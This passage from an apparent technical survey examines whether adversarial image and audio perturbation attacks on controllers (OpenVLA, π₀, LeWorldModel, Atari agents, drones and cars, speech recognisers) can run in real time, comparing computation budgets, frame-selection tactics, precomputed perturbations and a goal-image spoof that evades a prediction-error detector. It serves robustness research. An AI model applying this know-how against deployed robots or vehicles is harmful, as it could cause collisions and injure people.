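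OpenVLA outputs one action per image, so the attacker gets none of the extra time that chunks provide. At 20 decisions a second, even one iteration of ADVLA takes longer than the control period, and six take as long as seven decisions. Zhang and colleagues computed a new perturbation at every step of the standard simulator. The simulator almost certainly waited for each one, since they don't mention letting the simulated clock run in the meantime. Each run also had a limit on steps, not seconds, so a delay could not cause a failure.

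The attack might be fast enough against a similar policy that planned actions in chunks. Black and colleagues cite an inference time of 321 ms on an A100 for a version of OpenVLA that its developers had optimised for speed. Six iterations of the attack and one such inference take 681 ms in total. At 20 actions a second, the robot would have to carry out at least 14 actions per image to leave enough time for both.

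The shortcut could save even more time on π₀. Its image encoders take only 14 of the 73 ms, so a gradient step through them alone would take about 28 ms instead of 146. The attacker has at most 427 ms against a fast π₀ robot, which would allow 15 steps rather than two. Zhang and colleagues tested only OpenVLA, so it is unclear whether π₀ would fail as readily when its features change.

### Fifteen hours for one patch

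Zhang and colleagues compare their attack with the Untargeted Action Discrepancy Attack (UADA), which Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*. UADA computes a single colourful patch that disrupts OpenVLA at any stage of the robot's task. The patch is a small, plainly visible square, and the attack can change each pixel inside it without a tight limit.

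UADA measures its effect on the action. OpenVLA divides the range of each action component into 256 bins and chooses the bin with the highest probability. Neighbouring bins differ by only about 0.007, so an attack could change the chosen bin without noticeably changing the movement. UADA therefore aims for the value furthest from the correct one. If the correct value is 0.3 in a range from −1 to 1, the target is −1. Choosing the most probable bin also provides no useful gradient, so Wang and colleagues replace it with an average of all bins, weighted by probability:

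y_soft = Σ p_b · y_b

Here p_b is the probability of bin b and y_b its value. The attack reduces the squared distance between y_soft and the target.

In simulation, UADA's patch made 99.8% to 100% of runs fail, but so did a patch from an ordinary attack that only lowered the probability of the correct bin. UADA's loss helped when Wang and colleagues computed the patch with a version of OpenVLA trained on real-world data and then used it against the versions trained for LIBERO. On two groups of tasks, UADA made 99% and 93% of runs fail, compared with 61% and 65% for the ordinary attack.

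Each UADA update to the patch requires a gradient through the whole model, and the attack repeats this over a large set of recorded images. Zhang and colleagues report that producing one patch takes about 15 hours on an H100, and conclude that UADA is infeasible for assessing robustness in real time.

This compares UADA's offline computation time with ADVLA's online computation time. Once UADA's patch is complete, it requires practically no computation, so it is faster while the robot is running and more useful to an attacker with a deadline. The 15 hours spent making the patch equal the time ADVLA needs to process 150,000 images at six iterations each, which is the number of images a robot receives in a little over two hours at 20 images a second. ADVLA is much more convenient for a developer who wants to test a new model quickly, and its perturbations are far less visible.

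Wang and colleagues also ran 100 trials with a real robot arm that had to grasp, place and move objects, and the attack succeeded in more than 43% of them. This rate is well below the simulated result, but the attack needed no gradient steps while the arm was running. A later study, *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), notes that UADA exploits the way OpenVLA represents actions as language-model outputs. UADA's loss would need changes for a policy such as π₀, which outputs numbers directly.

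### Changing every camera image or one goal image

Some controllers, such as those that use the world model LeWorldModel, receive an image of the goal as well as the current camera image. LeWorldModel's encoder turns each image into 192 numbers. A planner then uses the model to predict the results of many action sequences and selects the one whose predicted result is closest to the numbers for the goal.

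Bhosikar, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Spoofing the Latent State*, attacked it in four simulated tasks, most thoroughly in Push-T, where the controller must push a T-shaped block to a given position. They rendered a second scene with the block somewhere else, then perturbed the original image until the encoder's output nearly matched its output for the false scene. This took 100 ordinary gradient steps and 20 more that kept every pixel at a whole-number brightness level, for a total of 0.46 seconds per image on one graphics card.

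The attack backpropagates only through the small encoder, so one step takes about 4 ms. It doesn't have to backpropagate through the planner, which evaluates 300 candidate sequences in each of 30 rounds.

Bhosikar and colleagues also tried shorter versions. They used a separate network to estimate the block's position from the encoder's output, and counted an attack as successful if this estimate was closer to the false position than to the true one.

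| Steps | Time per image | Attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 0.46 s | 73% |
| 25 | 0.10 s | 70% |
| 15 | 0.07 s | 62% |
| 10 | 0.04 s | 57% |

Cutting the attack short does little harm here, because even the ten-step version can change a pixel by seven brightness levels in total. That is more than the bound of four, so it meets the reach condition from a clean image. However, the table doesn't show how much the shorter versions would disrupt the planner. A separate figure of 57 ms per image for the full attack is an average over a batch of 250 images, and the whole batch takes about 14 seconds.

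An attacker can perturb the goal image or the camera images. The goal image stays the same throughout an episode, so the attacker only needs to compute one perturbation beforehand. The camera image changes, so the attacker has to compute a new perturbation whenever the controller plans again. The table shows how often the controller completed Push-T in 300 episodes.

| | Goal image, changed once | Camera images, changed at each replanning |
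|---|---|---|
| No attack | 87% | 87% |
| Random noise, 8/255 | 87.7% | 88.3% |
| Attack, 4/255 | 32.3% | 35.3% |
| Attack, 8/255 | 21.3% | 25.3% |
| Unperturbed picture of the false scene | 18.3% | 27.0% |

The extra computation during the episode did not help the attacker. In Two-Room, a navigation task, changing the goal image at a bound of 4/255 reduced task success from 86% to 38%, while changing the camera images reduced it to 46%.

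The attacker knows in advance exactly which goal image the planner will use and can tailor the perturbation to it without a deadline, whereas a universal perturbation has to work on unseen scenes.

A false goal image is also harder to detect than perturbed camera images. LeWorldModel can compare each camera image with its own prediction and raise an alarm if they differ too much. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of clean sequences, this check caught 57% of the sequences in which every camera image carried a perturbation of up to 4/255. It can't catch a false goal, because the model never predicts the goal image. Bhosikar and colleagues suggest comparing the goal with the first camera image but did not test this.

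The attack on the goal image works only if the controller receives its goal as a picture, which OpenVLA and π₀ don't. Its effect also depends on the task. When the task was to move a cube with a robot arm, the attack lowered the controller's success rate only from 70% to 53%, partly because the cube was already close enough to its goal at the start of 73% of episodes.

All the experiments ran in simulation, and the attacker had access to the encoder's weights and to the simulator that rendered the false scenes. Each Push-T episode ended after 50 steps, however long the computation took. The results for the camera images therefore show how much damage the attack does when it finishes, but not whether it would finish in time.

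### Choosing among prepared perturbations

CopyCAT used one stored pattern per action to control Atari agents. *Test-time Adversarial Takeover* (Yin, Chai and colleagues, 2026) reports a related approach for diffusion policies, which produce actions through a chain of refinements that makes gradient steps especially slow. The attack prepares a small set of perturbations offline, and during operation it only selects one or none at each replanning step. Selection needs no gradients, so the length of the refinement chain affects only the preparation.

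Yin and colleagues tested an attack meant to bring a robot to a place the attacker had chosen instead of the policy's own goal. They ran it on three simulated tasks (block pushing, a delivery drone and an indoor robot) and on a real wheeled robot in a corridor. The attack succeeded in all 40 trials of every task, though the true success rate for each task could still be as low as about 93% at the 95% confidence level.

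A comparison method failed in all 160 trials, but it was a weak baseline. It took its target movements from the attacked policy's response to a shifted goal, and the policy had learned to reach only one goal. In the block-pushing task, the policy failed in all 40 attempts at a shifted goal even without an attack. The comparison shows that this way of choosing a target doesn't work, but provides little evidence of how the main method would compare with other attacks.

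In the simulated indoor task, individual perturbations shifted the policy's output in the intended direction on only 66% to 70% of recorded images, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The attack still succeeded every time because replanning, which normally lets a controller correct its mistakes, also let the attacker correct errors with the next selection. When Yin and colleagues kept the same perturbation throughout a run of the block-pushing task, the movement drifted off course.

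Four of the researchers made the selections in these trials, so the results don't show that an automatic program, or someone who had not worked on the project, would succeed as often. The preparation required the policy's weights, and the changes to the images were digital. The perturbation bound was 64/255, or 16 times ADVLA's, so a person watching the video would probably notice the changes. Yin and colleagues also describe their test settings as controlled and leave attacks without access to the weights for later work.

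### Which attacks kept up with a moving robot

Of the attacks on large or diffusion-based policies described here, the one on the wheeled robot is the clearest demonstration of real-time operation, because the policy ran eight times a second while the robot drove through the corridor. UADA's trials on a robot arm also demonstrate real-time operation, but with a lower success rate.

| Attack | Computation per image during operation | Evidence of real-time operation |
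|---|---|---|
| ADVLA, six steps | 0.36 s | None: simulator almost certainly waited |
| LeWorldModel, camera images | 0.46 s | None: episodes limited by steps, not time |
| LeWorldModel, goal image | None | No deadline to meet, but only in simulation |
| UADA | Practically none | Real robot arm, more than 43% success |
| Prepared set of perturbations | Selection only | Real wheeled robot, 40 of 40 trials |

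ADVLA and the camera-image attack compute perturbations fast enough that real-time versions are plausible against a policy with long action chunks. To demonstrate one, experimenters would have to keep the robot or the simulated clock running and record when each image arrived, when its perturbation was ready and when the policy needed it. The share of perturbations that arrived on time would matter as much as the failure rate, because each late one would leave a whole chunk of actions unperturbed.

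## Choosing when to attack and predicting the next observation

The attacks that kept up with a moving robot had finished their gradient steps before the run. An attacker who computes perturbations during the run can instead ease the time pressure by attacking only some images or by starting before the image arrives. Skipping images lowers the average workload, but each perturbation still takes as long to compute. Starting early allows more time for each perturbation but requires the attacker to predict what the camera will show.

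### Every tenth frame or only the decisive ones

Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, attacked an agent that had learned Pong with A3C, a close relative of A2C. They used FGSM with a perturbation bound of 0.001 and tried three ways of attacking less often:

- perturb every tenth frame and leave the nine in between clean
- compute a new perturbation on every tenth frame and reuse it on the nine in between
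- perturb a frame only if the critic's estimate of future reward is above 1.4

In Kos and Song's experiments, perturbing only every tenth frame did little harm, but reusing each perturbation on the next nine frames worked as well as computing a new one for every frame. The attack guided by the critic was also very effective, although it perturbed only about 120 frames per game, slightly fewer than the 125 perturbed by the attack on every tenth frame. Choosing the right frames therefore mattered far more than how many were perturbed. These comparisons are approximate because the paper shows the scores only as curves.

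Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, chose frames by how strongly the agent prefers one action over another:

c(s) = max π(s, a) − min π(s, a)

Here π(s, a) is the probability that the agent chooses action a in state s, and the maximum and minimum are over all actions. For a DQN agent, the program first converts the estimated scores into probabilities. In Pong, c is small while the ball is far from the paddle, because the choice of action hardly matters then, and large when the ball is about to arrive. The attacker perturbs a frame only if c reaches a threshold β, and tries to make the agent take its least preferred action.

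Across five Atari games, attacking about 25% of the steps lowered the score as much as attacking all of them. The bound was 0.007.

A strong preference doesn't always mean that a mistake would do much harm. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) estimates the harm more directly, as the drop in expected reward that an attack starting at a given step would cause. Measuring this drop at every step would require repeatedly running the environment under attack, so a trained network predicts it for several steps ahead.

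Selective attacks have done less well in some newer tests. In *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), two of them, Skip and S-T, reduced the agent's reward less than other methods did. The paper attributes this to too much emphasis on attacking rarely. Zhang and colleagues' attack on world-model controllers also lost most of its effect when it perturbed only every fourth frame.

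For a selective attack to work, its damage has to last through the clean frames between perturbations. In Pong, an agent that misses the ball loses a point whatever it sees afterwards. A robot may recover. When Yin and colleagues selected no perturbation, the policy returned to normal behaviour with its next action chunk. *Beyond Patch Removal* (2026) notes that most tests of robot policies keep the perturbation in place for the whole run, so they can't measure how long its effect lasts after it is removed.

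### A lower average load with the same deadline

If computing a perturbation takes time C and the attacker perturbs one frame in N, the average computing time is C/N per frame, but each perturbation still takes C. On Tekgul and Marchal's Pong agent, for example, 1,000 gradient steps would take 78 frames. An attacker who perturbed only every 80th frame could keep up on average, but each perturbation would be ready 78 frames after the frame it was made for.

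Tekgul and Marchal consider Lin and colleagues' attack too slow even if it runs only on every Nth state. Lin and colleagues used Carlini and Wagner's slow method and reported no timings. The self-driving car had the same problem, stalling on each attacked frame even though PGD ran on only every third one.

Decisive frames probably come in groups, since a ball takes several frames to reach the paddle. Suppose an attack takes four control periods to compute each perturbation and a quarter of the frames are decisive. The attack can just keep up on average, but it falls behind whenever several decisive frames follow one another.

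Selecting the frames takes little extra time because the attacker computes c with one forward pass, which the first gradient step also uses. Skipping frames also saves power and leaves more of a shared processor to the controller. Lin and colleagues, however, attacked few frames in order to avoid detection.

### A generator with a switch

In *Learning When to Use Adaptive Adversarial Image Perturbations against Autonomous Vehicles*, Yoon, Jafarnejadsani and Voulgaris (2022) combined a perturbation generator with an estimate of whether the attack is likely to work at that moment. They tested it on simulated drones and cars that follow a target. An object detector, YOLOv5, draws a box around the target in each camera image, and the controller steers to keep the box centred and at a certain size. The attack tries to make the detector report a false box and miss the real ones.

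The program processes each image as follows:

1. A state estimator combines the image with information from earlier ones, because a single image doesn't show how fast anything is moving.
2. A reinforcement-learning agent chooses the position and size of the false box.
3. The generator computes a perturbation for this box in one forward pass.
4. A switch decides whether to add the perturbation to the image.

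The switch depends on the generator's loss, which is low when the detector reports the false box and nothing else. Two networks predict this loss. One receives only the estimated state, and the other also receives the chosen box. If the prediction for the chosen box is lower than the general one, the program attacks. Both values include some random variation to reflect the networks' uncertainty. (The printed algorithm has the comparison the wrong way round, but the description in the text fits the purpose.)

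The switch is meant to make the attack less conspicuous. It saves no time on the generator, which computes a perturbation for every image whether or not the program uses it.

*Learning Image Attacks toward Vision Guided Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), an earlier version of the work without the switch, reports running times on an RTX 2070 graphics card. The attack took 7.0 ms per image, while ten gradient steps took 307.5 ms, or about 31 ms each. At most three steps would have fitted in the 100 ms control period. The attack's generator produced perturbations about as good as those from the ten steps, with an average loss of 17.2 compared with 19.5 for the ten steps.

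The table shows how often the vehicles collided in the 2022 experiments. Each figure covers 50 runs, the last ten from each of five training sessions.

| Simulated task | No attack | 20 gradient steps | Generator, every image | Generator with switch | Images attacked with switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone approaching a car | 0% | 0% | 76% | 52% | 55% |
| Drone among cars and trucks | 0% | 0% | 36% | 20% | 43% |
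| Car following another | 0% | 30% | 74% | 76% | 73% |
| Car following another in traffic | 6% | 4% | 2% | 10% | 50% |

In traffic, the attacker succeeded if the car collided or fell more than 50 metres behind. The attacker's average reward at the end of a run was 3.7 without an attack, 9.9 with the generator on every image, and 9.3 with the switch.

With the switch, the program attacked fewer images, but it also caused fewer collisions in both drone tasks. It kept its full effect only in the third task. The switch probably did not pick good moments. If it had, the program would have attacked more often when the loss was low, giving a negative correlation between attack frequency and loss. Yoon and colleagues report correlations of −0.06 and −0.11 for the drone tasks, which are very weak, and 0.26 and 0.24 for the car tasks, which have the wrong sign. They did not compare the switch with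 one that attacked the same share of images at random, which would have been useful.

The comparison with gradient steps is also hard to interpret. In the first three tasks, the 20 steps took about a second, so each perturbation was badly out of date by the time it was ready. The perturbations had little effect even though their strength setting was 16 times the generator's. In traffic, both methods used the same low strength setting, and the gradient steps left the images practically unchanged. Yoon and colleagues report that the gradient steps were as effective as their own method with a setting above 0.2.

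Yoon and colleagues also tried the attack on a real drone, a small DJI Tello that followed a bottle around an office. The drone crashed after the attack had trained on it for ten minutes. This shows that the system can run outside a simulator, but they report only this one crash and give no success rate or timings for the drone.

### Hearing the past and changing the future

Gong, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Real-Time Adversarial Attacks*, studied an attacker who has to act before the input is complete. Their target was a network that recognises ten spoken commands, such as "stop" and "left", in one-second recordings. The attacker hears the recording as it arrives and can add noise only to the part still to come. If xₜ is the sound at time t and d is the delay for computing and playing the noise, the perturbation at time t is

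rₜ = g(x₁, x₂, …, xₜ₋d₋₁)

The attacker faces a trade-off because waiting lets them hear more of the recording but leaves less of it to change.

Gong and colleagues trained the function g to imitate a slower attack, which they call the expert. The expert uses the whole recording to search for the best moments to add five bursts of noise, each lasting 0.01 seconds. It needs no gradients, because it tries many combinations and keeps those that most reduce the network's confidence in the correct word. With ten candidates and 75 rounds, this takes about 750 runs of the target network per recording. Gong and colleagues ran the expert on more than 20,000 recordings, then trained a recurrent network, which processes a sequence piece by piece, to predict the expert's five moments from the part of the recording received so far.

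The trained network updates its predictions every 0.01 seconds and plays a burst as soon as the predicted moment arrives. With the loudest noise, it changed the recognised word in 43.5% of recordings, compared with 90.5% for the expert. On recordings that neither network had seen in training, the rate was 42.2%. These tests added the noise digitally and did not model how sound changes as it travels through the air.

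On average, the bursts were 0.1135 seconds off the expert's timing. The error was still 0.1091 seconds when the network had the whole recording as input, so most of it seems to come from imperfect imitation rather than from not knowing the future. One reason is that the expert's search is partly random and can give different answers for the same recording.

The network may also have learned little beyond typical timings. If the expert's bursts fell at random within the second, always guessing their average positions would give an error of about 0.13 seconds, not much worse than the network's. Gong and colleagues compared their attack with random noise but not with bursts at fixed times, so it is unclear how much listening to the speaker helped.

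Imitation would be harder in a closed loop because the attacker would have to predict both the scene and the effects of the attack.

Lin and colleagues' second attack predicts future images in order to lead an Atari agent to a state that the attacker has chosen. A video prediction network estimates where thousands of candidate action sequences would lead, and the program picks the one predicted to end closest to the target. It then perturbs the current frame so that the agent takes the first action in that sequence, and plans again for the next frame. For targets up to 40 steps ahead, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time in three of five games. It did worse in the other two, where enemies appear at random and the predictions were less accurate.

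This use of prediction doesn't give the attacker more time, because the program still computes each perturbation after the real frame arrives, and the planning takes additional time. An attacker could instead run the gradient steps on a predicted frame and have the perturbation ready when the real frame arrives, but Lin and colleagues did not test this.

### How long a perturbation stays useful

The simplest prediction is that the next image will look like the current one. An attacker who starts from an image m control periods old gains m periods of computing time, so the number of gradient steps that fit becomes

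K = ((m + 1) · T − r) / g, rounded down,

with the same symbols as in the original time budget. For the large network in the invented example there (T = 50 ms, r = 30 ms, g = 60 ms), K rises from 0 to 1 if the attacker starts one period early and to 2 if the attacker starts two periods early.

A single processor still can't complete a 60 ms step every 50 ms, so an attacker with a slow method has to start early and also reuse each perturbation on several images.

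Kos and Song provide the most direct evidence that an attacker can reuse a perturbation on later frames. They computed a new perturbation every tenth frame, and the perturbations were still effective when they were nine frames old. If computing a perturbation takes five frames and the attacker starts the next as soon as one is finished, each would be used when it is five to nine frames old, which is within the range they tested. But Kos and Song first applied each perturbation without delay to the frame it was computed from, so they did not test this schedule.

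Pong is also an unusually easy case because only the ball and the paddles change from one frame to the next. Even Tekgul and Marchal's stored patterns worked well there.

With a moving camera, the scene shifts underneath the perturbation. The shift in pixels is roughly the speed of the image, in pixels per second, multiplied by the age of the perturbation. Take an invented camera that sees 60 degrees across 224 pixels and turns at 30 degrees a second. Its image moves at about 112 pixels a second:

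| Age of the perturbation | Example | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| 17 ms | One frame at 60 images a second | 2 pixels |
| 50 ms | One frame at 20 images a second | 6 pixels |
| 500 ms | One chunk on a fast π₀ robot | 56 pixels |

A high frame rate makes it easier to reuse a perturbation on the next frame, but it doesn't help an attack that takes 500 ms to compute. If the camera stands still, only the moving objects shift in the image. A gradual change in brightness would probably tolerate a larger shift than a pattern that changes sign from pixel to pixel. A perturbation that no longer works by itself may still be useful as a warm start for the next image.

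Controllers that process several images at once add another difficulty, because the perturbation has to match each image's position in the sequence. *Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems* (2018) describes this problem for networks that classify short video clips, where the same frame needs a different perturbation if the clip starts a few frames earlier or later. *Temporal Shuffling for Defending Deep Action Recognition Models against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) uses this sensitivity as a defence and finds that reordering the frames greatly weakens an attack.

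An attacker can prepare for uncertain timing, with some tradeoff. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks against Video Recognition Networks* (2020) shifted its perturbation by a random number of frames throughout training. The trained perturbation fooled the classifier on 83% of videos, whichever frame it started on. But a video classifier's output doesn't affect its next input, as a controller's does, so this result doesn't show how well the method would work on a controller.

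A search found no measurements from 2025 or 2026 of how quickly a perturbation loses its effect on a moving robot or vehicle. Recent studies tend to avoid the question. For example, the PGD attack in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies* computes a separate perturbation for each observation instead of reusing one.

The closest recent result concerns old observations rather than old perturbations. *Homeward* (2026) tested simulated robots that were controlled at 20 Hz and acted on observations 0.25 seconds old, without an attacker. Their policies lost 15 to 48 points because they planned from positions the robot had already left and so repeated movements. An attacker who delayed every observation by 0.25 seconds to gain computing time could therefore do considerable damage without any perturbation. A test of late perturbations should give the policy each image on time,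 with a perturbation computed from an earlier image, and report the result for several delays and camera speeds.
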